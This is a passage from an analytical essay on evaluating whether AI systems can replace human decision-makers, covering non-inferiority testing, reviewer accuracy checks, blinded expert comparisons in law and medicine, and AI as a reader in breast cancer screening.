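Using a single reviewer per case would reduce the number of judgments from 1,682 to 1,051 but raise the number of applications to about 13,000. Adding reviewers would increase the judgments and reduce the applications, but at this correlation the test would still need at least about 315 discordant cases, however many reviewers judged each one.

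One person would need about 54 hours, or a week and a half of work, to make 1,682 judgments at the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who took roughly two minutes per choice. Comparisons in *GDPval* took an hour or more each, and at that pace the same number would take a full working year.

The office can save effort by using closed applications, which officials have already decided. But it has to make sure the system never saw those decisions in training, because the system could repeat them from memory. Calderon and colleagues list this risk as a limitation of their experiments, some of which used well-known public datasets.

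### Careless reviewing helps a bad machine

The calculation so far treats the reviewers' choices as the truth. Suppose instead that the machine's decision is the worse one in 60 percent of pairs. Perfect reviewers would give it a score of 40 percent, and it would fail. But if reviewers pick the better decision only 60 percent of the time, the machine wins 60 percent of the pairs it deserves to win and 40 percent of those it deserves to lose:

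0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The machine scores 48 percent and passes the 1,051-comparison test about half the time. The table shows how the same machine does when better and worse reviewers judge its decisions.

| Reviewers pick the better decision | Machine's expected score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 40% | almost none |
| 90% | 42% | almost none |
| 75% | 45% | 2.5% |
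| 60% | 48% | about half |
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 50% | 90% |

A larger sample makes this worse. The machine's expected score with the careless panel is above 45 percent, so with 10,000 comparisons it would pass almost every time.

A superiority test has the opposite weakness, because careless reviewers can hide a machine's real advantage. If the machine makes the better decision in 60 percent of pairs, the same reviewers prefer its decision in only 52 percent, and the test has only about a one-in-four chance of showing that it is better than the official. An office that runs a superiority test therefore has a reason to find careful reviewers, whereas a developer who needs to pass a non-inferiority test gains from careless ones. Drug trials have the same problem. If patients skip their pills, a poor drug can look like a good one and pass as "not inferior".

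### Seeded pairs

The office can address this problem by including comparisons whose answer it already knows. According to *SoK*, examining bodies similarly mix scripts with known scores into high-stakes exams to catch graders who have become stricter or more lenient. To make a seeded pair, the office could take a sound decision and write a second version that ignores a medical letter in the file. Reviewers would see this pair among the ordinary ones without knowing that it is a check.

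The table suggests that reviewers should be right at least 75 percent of the time. With a five-point margin, that accuracy limits a machine that is worse in 60 percent of pairs to a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If a panel's true accuracy is 85 percent, the office needs about 170 seeded judgments to show with the usual confidence that it is above 75 percent. If a panel fails the check, its comparisons are void and don't show that the machine is bad. The office then has to train or replace the reviewers and start again.

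The office could correct the results for the measured error. If reviewers are right 60 percent of the time, each point the score falls below 50 represents five points of real difference, so a score of 48 percent implies that the machine is better in 40 percent of pairs. But the correction also multiplies the uncertainty by five, so after 1,051 comparisons the true figure could lie anywhere between about 25 and 55 percent.

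Seeded pairs work only if they are as hard as the real ones. Anyone can spot a refusal addressed to the wrong person, so a panel could score 95 percent on such pairs and still be guessing on the real ones. The office should include small faults as well as large ones and, because of the results of *JudgmentBench*, make the faulty decision the longer one in many of the pairs. Questions of pure discretion are harder to seed because no answer is certain. For these, the office can at best damage a good decision in a way everyone agrees makes it worse.

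### Rare, severe errors

A win rate gives every loss the same weight, so reviewers have to record severe errors separately if the office wants to know how often the system makes them. Even then, the sample is far too small to estimate that rate.

Suppose reviewers find no severe error by the machine in any of the 561 cases. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁶¹. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.5 percent, so the office can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.5 percent. Dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. A city that handles 100,000 applications a year, 8 percent of them discordant, could still have about 40 severe errors a year among the discordant cases alone.

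To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 cases with no severe errors. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000. These figures also hold only if reviewers notice every severe error. The office can use seeded pairs to estimate the share they catch. If they catch only four in five, the bound from 561 cases rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.7 percent.

The office can feasibly check 30,000 cases if nobody has to compare the human and AI decisions in each one. It could run the system on closed applications and have auditors read only the refusals, since a wrongful refusal is the error it fears most. It can also test the system on deliberately difficult files, which will reveal kinds of error that a random sample misses but can't show how common those errors are in ordinary work.

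### A published rule for replacing human judges

Calderon and colleagues have published a complete rule of this kind, the Alternative Annotator Test. They wrote it for researchers who want to replace annotators with a language model. Annotators label data by hand, for example by marking reviews as positive or negative. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. A benefits office could run it with three officials who each decide whether the same 100 files show hardship.

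1. The three officials and the AI each decide every file independently.

2. The office sets one official aside, say Anna, and treats the other two as the reference. On each file it calculates what share of the two agree with Anna, and what share agree with the AI.

3. It calculates how often the AI agrees with the other two at least as well as Anna does, and how often Anna does at least as well as the AI. A tie counts for both. Suppose the AI is closer on 25 files, Anna is closer on 20, and they tie on 55. The AI's figure is then 80 percent and Anna's is 75.

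4. A statistical test (a paired *t*-test) determines whether the AI's figure is reliably higher than Anna's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the AI is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd-workers, who do small online tasks for pay. With an allowance of 0.2 the AI clearly beats Anna. With no allowance, a lead of five files in 100 could easily be chance.

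5. The office repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other two officials, and applies a correction because three tests offer more chances of a lucky result than one.

6. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the officials, which here means two of the three.

The allowance is a non-inferiority margin in different units. When ties count for both sides, the gap between the two figures is the AI's share of wins minus its share of losses. An allowance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a score of 45 percent in the benefits office's test, and the 0.2 suggested for experts corresponds to 40 percent. Allowances this large are one reason so few items are enough. Allowing a larger gap for experts makes sense for labelling data, where expert time is the main expense. It is poorly suited to decisions about people, because institutions tend to use experts where mistakes matter most, and the test would tolerate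 the largest shortfall there. However, Calderon and colleagues let users choose another value and justify it by how serious errors would be.

In their own trials on ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test on nine of them, but success varied within a single job. On images of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. The benefits office would have to test decisions about income, household and hardship separately, because a pass on the average could hide a failure on one of them.

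Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor for projects in which different people label different items. They repeatedly draw three human labels per item, replace one with the AI's, and check whether agreement within the group falls. The AI passes if disagreement grows by no more than a tenth, after allowing for chance. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed with the best prompt for each. On one dataset of photographs, which also had known correct labels, 8 of the 9 set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

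That is good evidence for the method, but only where people broadly agree. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, which makes the rule more lenient. Omar and colleagues measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

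Both versions reward agreement with colleagues. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels in fixed categories, the ideal AI under their rule always gives the majority's answer. If two of the three officials misread the hardship rule in the same way, an AI that read it correctly would lose to them, and nobody would look at its reasons. In a blinded comparison, a reviewer reads both decisions and might notice that the minority is right.

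The Alternative Annotator Test is still a good first step, because it needs no reviewers and only 100 files. If the system fails, the office can read the files on which the system and the officials disagreed. Unless the system's decision was better in many of them, there is little point in deciding 7,000 applications twice.

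## What have experts chosen when they compared human and AI work blind?

Experts who compared written work without knowing its source have mostly preferred the AI's. Law professors preferred it by about three to one. Professionals in 44 occupations at first narrowly favoured human work, but later rated the best model's work at least as good in about three out of four comparisons. Doctors who compared an AI system with physicians at a Boston clinic found no clear difference overall. In another medical study, reviewers favoured the AI, but they knew which recommendations came from it.

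### What the experts preferred

*GDPval* covers the widest range of work. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US GDP, and within them the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Experienced professionals turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to taking reservations. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled products, one by a human and the others by AI models.

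In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons. Graders rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-4o better in 12.5 percent of comparisons and that of the newer GPT-5 better in 39.0 percent. Models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and they won steadily less often as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to parity in some sectors, including government, where the occupations included social workers and compliance officers.

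Those scores are now out of date. In a later summary, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model at roughly 74 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these figures count ties as wins. If 40 of GPT-5.5's 84.9 points were ties, the benefits office's rule of half a point per tie would lower its score to about 65 percent. Scores from different years are also comparable only if people did the grading each time, because OpenAI's automated grader is an imperfect substitute for human graders.

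The newest models are harder to compare with human professionals. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no *GDPval* score. A separate version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Muse Wonder Full second with 1857. These are Elo ratings, which measure competitors relative to one another, so they don't show how often either model would beat a professional. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means the leader would score about 51 percent against the runner-up.

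Salinas and colleagues ran a narrower but more uniform comparison. It involved sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools who all taught contracts from the same casebook. The professors wrote the questions, and the researchers selected 40, ranging from what a case had decided to how the law ought to work. Each professor then wrote short answers to some of them. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

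The professors made 2,918 blinded comparisons, each time picking the answer they would rather give a student. No ties were allowed. Gemini won about 76 percent of its comparisons with professors' answers, and NotebookLM won about 75 percent. Every professor chose the AI answers more often than the human ones, and the lowest individual rate was 56 percent. The models' lead was almost as large on hypothetical cases as on recall questions. The models dated from August 2025. When the researchers later used another language model as the judge, it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 and other new models even higher.

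The comparisons covered only 40 questions, each appearing about 73 times on average. The result is therefore solid for these questions and professors but less certain for others.

The results were closer in the Boston clinic. Brodeur and colleagues had three physicians from a panel of eight evaluate each patient's case, both by comparing the work of AMIE and the clinic's doctors side by side and by scoring each separately. The separate scores showed no statistically significant difference in how appropriate or safe the treatment plans were, but the doctors' plans scored significantly better on practicality (p = 0.003) and cost (p = 0.004).

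A benefits office could not treat that result as a pass. With 98 cases, the uncertainty on a win rate is up to ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real shortfall of five points. The researchers also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because of delays, so the result is an average over two versions of the system.

The blinding was also weaker than it seems from the 59 percent of cases in which evaluators guessed correctly. They guessed in only 84 percent of cases, so about 70 percent of their guesses were right. All eight evaluators were authors of the paper, and some had supervised AMIE's conversations with other patients, which may have taught them to recognize its writing.

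*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic. An AI system made by K Health asked each patient roughly 25 questions by chat in five minutes and read the patient's medical record. It then recommended a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician saw the patient by video and made the actual decision.

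The AI and the physicians agreed fully in 262 of the 461 visits. Four experienced physicians served as adjudicators and reviewed the other 199 visits and a sample of the 262, spending about 20 minutes on each. For each case, at least two adjudicators scored both sets of recommendations as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. With the sample weighted to represent all 461 visits, the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1 percent of cases and the physicians' in 67.1 percent. The AI scored better in 20.8 percent of cases and the physician in 11.3 percent, and they tied in the remaining 67.9 percent. The AI's win rate is therefore 21 percent if ties count as losses, 55 percent if they count as half, 65 percent if they are left out and 89 percent if they count as wins.

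These adjudicators were not blinded to the source. They didn't know who the patient or the physician was, but the AI's recommendations had a fixed structure and the physicians' were partly free text, so the two were easy to tell apart. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees had a role in the adjudication. The adjudicators may have favoured the AI or held it to a stricter standard, and there is no way to tell which from the scores. Reformatting both sets of recommendations, as the Boston researchers did, would have reduced the problem.

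The four comparisons also differ in what the reviewers saw, what each side knew, and whether anyone's treatment or work depended on the result.

| Study | What reviewers compared | Better-informed side | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Documents, slides, spreadsheets and other finished work | Roughly equal | None |
| Salinas and colleagues | Short written answers | One AI model, which had the casebook | None |
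| Brodeur and colleagues | Diagnosis lists and treatment plans | Doctors | Patients saw AMIE's possible diagnoses, but doctors decided |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals | Doctors | Doctors decided, with the AI's advice available |

### Documents and decisions

A benefits office needs to know whether an AI reaches better results, but reviewers who compare two finished documents also judge how they look. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The models' win rates varied widely by file type, with Claude doing better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and GPT-5 on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different occupations produce different types of file, so the variation may partly come from differences in the work.

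The researchers also showed how much a model can gain from better presentation. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, so they wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its pages to images, look at them and fix what was wrong. With this prompt, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since the prompt also told the model to check that its work was correct. Even so, five points is as large as the non-inferiority margin in the benefits office's example.

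The law professors' answers were plain text, so the main concerns were length and structure. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers roughly matched the AI answers to the human ones in both respects. They also deleted opening disclaimers that the model was not a lawyer. Some answers were still longer than the ones they were compared with, and longer answers won more often.

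Salinas and colleagues therefore tested how much of the AI's lead the answers' style could explain. They measured seven features of each answer, including its length, organisation, readability and apparent confidence. They used only the differences in these features to predict how often the AI would win, then compared the prediction with the professors' choices. The models consistently won more often than predicted, most clearly in the comparisons where their style gave them the least advantage.

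This is good evidence that the professors were responding to more than style, although the seven features are counts of words and sentence patterns and may miss other aspects of good writing. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, offers an explanation in the Stanford Law School podcast episode *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*. He thinks the AI answers were more complete and covered edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors often went straight to the point. Completeness is part of the substance of a legal answer, but a student with a simple question might have been better served by the short one.

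The researchers also considered whether the AI answers might satisfy the typical professor but have serious flaws that the most able professors would notice. They measured each professor's ability by the win rate of that professor's own answers. Professors whose answers did well were no more likely than the others to reject the AI's. This makes such flaws less likely, but with only sixteen judges the check could have missed a real difference. Someone who writes good answers is also not necessarily good at spotting mistakes in other people's.

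A merely adequate answer could pass Volokh's test, which only requires a machine to match the average performer. The flaws that only the best reviewers notice could be the ones that harm people. For example, a hardship decision might read well to most officials but rest on a regulation that changed last month.

The Cedars-Sinai study is closest to a comparison of decisions, because physicians have to decide what to prescribe and when to refer. But its scoring may have helped the AI. Adjudicators were to score management as optimal if the diagnosis was appropriate and the treatment followed clinical guidelines, and K Health had built rules from such guidelines into its system. The adjudicators could allow for context, such as a patient's travel plans, but a physician with a sound reason to depart from a guideline relied on them to recognise it.

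The AI's lead also came largely from urinary cases, which made up about a fifth of the visits but contributed about two-thirds of its net advantage. For urinary symptoms, the AI had the better score in 40.8 percent of cases and the physician in 9.2 percent. For vaginal symptoms, the figures were equal at 14.4 percent each, and for respiratory symptoms the AI led only by 15.9 to 11.7 percent. The most common reason adjudicators gave for rating a physician lower was that the physician had left out a useful test or treated without one. A clinic could use these results to justify a proper blinded test of the system on urinary infections, but they offer much less support for letting it handle all sore throats.

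Peer review of scientific papers also ends in a decision about whether to publish. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated the criticisms in human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the lowest-rated human reviewer, and the difference in correctness was not statistically significant. But the scientists did not rate advice about whether to publish, and an AI can find more important problems in a paper and still give the editor worse advice.

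### What each side knew

*GDPval* gave the full context of each task in its prompts. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing.

The professors worked under tighter limits, because the researchers gave them little time and asked them to do no background research, to imitate a conversation after class. That is a fair comparison if the AI is to replace such conversations. It is weaker evidence of how the models would do against a professor with time to do research, and officials who decide hardship cases can usually look up the rules. The casebook doesn't seem to have helped NotebookLM much. Even on questions that the casebook answered, NotebookLM won only 42 percent of its comparisons with Gemini, which did not have the book.

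The doctors in Boston had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only a text conversation. The doctors could also read that conversation, and they reported doing so in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned. In 57 percent of those 44, they thought reading it had definitely or probably changed what they did, so AMIE was partly being compared with doctors who had its help.

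Brodeur and colleagues argue that missing information also explains why AMIE's plans were less practical and more expensive. A cautious doctor who couldn't examine the patient would also rule out fewer diagnoses and order more tests. AMIE might well do better with the patient's record. But a clinic has to judge the system it would use, and if that system sees only the chat, the clinic's patients will pay for the extra tests.

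Cutting the lists of diagnoses to equal length also removed suggestions from AMIE's list, which was usually the longer one. AMIE's full list included the final diagnosis in 88 cases, but its first three suggestions included it in 73, so the cut may sometimes have removed the right answer before the evaluators saw it.

Test conditions can instead favour the machine. In the earlier study *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an older version of AMIE and primary care physicians consulted patient actors by text chat in 149 scenarios. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 criteria. Doctors don't normally consult by text chat, which Brodeur and colleagues list as a weakness of the earlier research. In their own study, doctors saw patients in person or by video, and AMIE's lead disappeared. The patients, models and available information had also changed, so the text chat may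 explain only part of the difference. Still, an office that tests its officials on an unfamiliar interface could make its machine look better than it is.

In the Cedars-Sinai clinic, the AI made its recommendations before the physician spoke to the patient. Patients sometimes told the physician things that added to or contradicted what they had said in the chat. The adjudicators read transcripts of both the chat and the call, so they scored the AI using information it didn't have. Changed or inconsistent stories were one of the main reasons they rated physicians higher. The physicians could also see the AI's recommendations if they scrolled down, and nobody knows how many did. If many of them followed good advice from the AI, the physicians and the AI look more alike than they would have if the physicians had decided alone.

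However, the study excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, or about one in five, because the AI withheld its recommendations when it had low confidence about whether a patient needed emergency care. A clinic could reasonably let a system decide only when its confidence is high, provided that people handle the rest. But the clinic should then report the result as a score on about four-fifths of the work, excluding some of the hardest cases.

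### Serious errors and real patients

Three of the studies counted serious errors separately from preferences. The law professors could flag any answer as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers and 12.1 percent of their colleagues'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1 percent to almost 40 percent, so the models were much safer than the average professor but not safer than the most careful one. Neither figure would include a confident mistake that the judge believed.

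For *GDPval*, new experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost to the human's. They rated about 3 percent of these catastrophic, meaning that using them would be harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26 percent or so were unusable. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the human's, and in 23 percent of ratings the new expert thought the model's product was better. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up fewer than 2 in 100 comparisons. The rate of catastrophic products could be higher, because the experts did not check those that had won.

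A rate of two dangerous outputs in 100 could be tolerable for slide decks that someone reads before a meeting. At that rate, a benefits office that decided 8,000 cases a year where the human and the AI disagreed would make about 160 dangerous decisions.

At Cedars-Sinai, the adjudicators rated 2.8 percent of the AI's recommendations and 4.6 percent of the physicians' as potentially harmful. Examples included failing to send someone with COVID-19 and shortness of breath to an emergency department, and prescribing a drug without accounting for a known allergy. These rates correspond to about 13 and 21 visits, too few to show that the AI was safer.

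Only the two medical studies involved real patients, and in both a doctor was involved before any treatment. In Boston, a physician watched every conversation live and was told to stop it if there was a risk of harm. No conversation had to be stopped, but the physician spoke to the patient three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The researchers withheld AMIE's treatment plans, so no patient followed one. At Cedars-Sinai, every patient saw a physician, and Zeltzer and colleagues had no data on what happened to the patients afterwards.

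## What does double reading in radiology show about independent judgment?

In much of Europe, two readers, most of them radiologists, judge every breast screening case. Each examines the woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, many programmes send the case to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. Unlike the Cedars-Sinai researchers, screening programmes usually later learn what happened to their patients. A cancer that both readers miss often comes to light within a few years, so researchers can work out who was right. The programmes' records show how knowing a colleague's decision affects a reader, and what happens when an AI system replaces one of the two readers.

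A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses, but also raises false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening exams. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

Two readers can also miss the same cancer without influencing each other. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 screens in Norway. After these screens, 911 women developed an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed between a screening that found no cancer and the next one. Both readers had judged the mammogram normal in 735 of these cases.

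### When the second reader knows the first result

Radiologists call a second reader "blinded" if the reader cannot see the first decision. "Independent reading" is a clearer term for this, because "blinded" can also describe reviewers who see both decisions but not their sources.

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues found only one earlier study that directly compared independent second readers with second readers who knew the first reader's result in a working screening programme. Klompenhouwer and colleagues ran that study in the south of the Netherlands, where the programme switched between the two arrangements every month. It covered 87,487 mammograms, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. The programme caught 83 percent of cancers with independent second readers and 76 percent with informed ones.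 For every 1,000 women, independent reading led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer cancers appearing later, and 4.4 more recalls.

Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres, where every disagreement went to arbitration. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers who didn't know this (independent reading) disagreed in 38.6 percent of cases, and those who did (informed reading) disagreed in 33.0 percent. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, knowing this made almost no difference to how often second readers disagreed. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96 percent of women under independent reading and 4.16 percent under informed reading. They found cancer at about the same rate, 8.8 and 8.6 per 1,000 women.

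Independent reading was associated with more recalls in the Netherlands and fewer in England, probably because the two programmes handle disagreements differently. In the Dutch programme, copying a first reader's recall changed nothing, because the woman would have been recalled anyway. Copying could matter only when the first reader had seen nothing, because it then suppressed a second opinion that might have caught a cancer. In England, a second reader who copied a recall could keep the case from going to arbitrators, who might have decided against further tests.

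The English evidence is weaker because the reading arrangements were not randomly assigned. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was independent, even though they decided first and could not have been copying the second reader. Centres that chose independent reading may have had different staff or patients. However, six centres used both arrangements, and their results were similar to the overall results.

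Readers also seem to defer more to some colleagues than to others. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 cases from a Scottish service where the second reader could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they did not know which second readers had looked at the first opinion and had no data on interval cancers.

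A benefits office would face the same problem if its officials saw the AI's decision before making their own. An official who regards the system as a senior colleague will agree with it more often, so the office will find fewer disagreements to review. The test results would look reassuring because the official had stopped judging cases independently.

### An AI system as one of the readers

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Sweden, two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists held a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus the AI on the same women. One radiologist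 plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers and recalled 4 percent fewer women than two radiologists did, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

Not every system does this well. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* describes a British site that ran a commercial algorithm as a silent third reader on nearly 10,000 mammograms, with no effect on the women's care. Experts at the site concluded that the algorithm was not yet accurate enough for the national screening programme. A benefits office could test its own system the same way, collecting cases where it and the staff disagree before it affects any applicant.

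Eisemann and colleagues' study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software showed radiologists the AI's opinion in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the worklist before the radiologist read them. For the most suspicious ones, a "safety net" alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The other radiologist reading the same examination saw the AI's results only if they also chose to use the software.

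With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. But the radiologists decided case by case whether to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this statistically and tested the correction in several ways, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem.

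They also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent, and the AI group would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers and recalled 15 percent fewer women than the comparison group. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. The calculation includes those 20 as missed, but it cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would appear only during later follow-up.

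MASAI, another Swedish trial, assigned 105,934 women at random to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the AI's marks on the images, so they did not judge independently of it.

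Over the whole trial, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. The final result was about interval cancers, because finding more tumours at screening is of limited use if just as many women are later diagnosed with one that screening missed.

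In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (82 women) and 1.76 without (93 women). The non-inferiority margin allowed the AI-supported rate to be up to 20 percent higher than the standard one. The estimated rate was 12 percent lower, with a range of uncertainty from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this standard. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups.

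This is strong evidence for the whole procedure, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram, but it does not show what the AI would have achieved alone. In all three studies radiologists could overrule the AI, so the results also depend on how they used that option.

### When only the AI raises the alarm

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, looked at what the consensus discussions did with each kind of flag.

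| Who flagged the mammogram | Cases discussed | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists but not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The radiologists dismissed flags much more often when only the AI had raised them. They recalled about a third as many women flagged only by the AI as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet found twice as many cancers in the AI-flagged group. They recalled more than half of the women flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI, and only 9 of the 360 recalled had cancer.

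The high cancer rate among the 86 recalled women doesn't show that there were cancers among the 1,800 whom the panels dismissed, or that the panels should have trusted the AI more. The panels may have picked out the few convincing AI flags and correctly rejected the rest. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledged that the AI may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, in which case the low recall rate need not reflect mistrust. They planned to check how many of the dismissed women later developed interval cancers.

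Panels also dismiss correct warnings from human readers. In the Norwegian data, consensus panels had discussed 117 of the 911 women with interval cancer and decided not to recall them. To judge how arbitrators treat AI, researchers need to know what happened to the women the arbitrators did not recall.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and followed the women's records for 39 months after screening. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained. One version of the process used the original decisions of both human readers, and the other kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader with a Google AI system. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two versions. They could tell which cases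 involved the AI because its marks appeared on the images, while the human readers' opinions were on paper.

The version with AI passed, with a sensitivity of 49.2 percent after arbitration, compared with 48.0 percent for the human version, well within a margin of five points. Both figures are low because they are measured against every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that no reader could have been expected to see.

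Arbitration removed most of the AI's main advantage, though. Doctors had found 371 of the cancers only after the original screening, either between screenings or at the next one. The two human readers together had flagged 51 of these, while the first reader and the AI had flagged 124. The arbitrators kept 21 of the early warnings from the two humans (about two-fifths), but only 31 of those from the first reader and the AI (a quarter).

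In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and on 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had wrongly flagged. When they dismissed an AI flag, they were right about 96 percent of the time. Recalling all 2,400 of these women would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, compared with six or seven for the extra recalls made by the second readers in the study of 99,013 screens. A screening programme could reasonably decline to recall everyone the AI flagged, even knowing that some cancers would be missed.

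Some of the 93 correct flags were also less useful than they sound. Warren and colleagues could check the tumour's location in 84 of these women. In 36, the AI had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong part of the breast. In 24 it had marked only the tumour, and in 20 it had marked the tumour along with other areas. The remaining four women had more than one tumour, and the AI had found one but missed another. The arbitrators could also compare the new images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. If an area had not changed in three years, they had a sensible reason to dismiss the warning.

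The study therefore shows how much a result can depend on the arbitrators, but it doesn't show that they were prejudiced against the AI. A benefits office that measured only the final decisions would conclude that its system was about as good as a second official. It would not learn that the system had flagged more than twice as many of the hard cases as the official had, and that its arbitrators had rejected most of those flags.

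The extra arbitrations also used up some of the time that the AI saved. At one centre, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9 to 9.4 percent, because the AI's readings differed from the first reader's more often than a second human reader's would have. Even if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 36 percent there and 44 percent at the other centre.

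### Does it matter that arbitrators know it is the AI?

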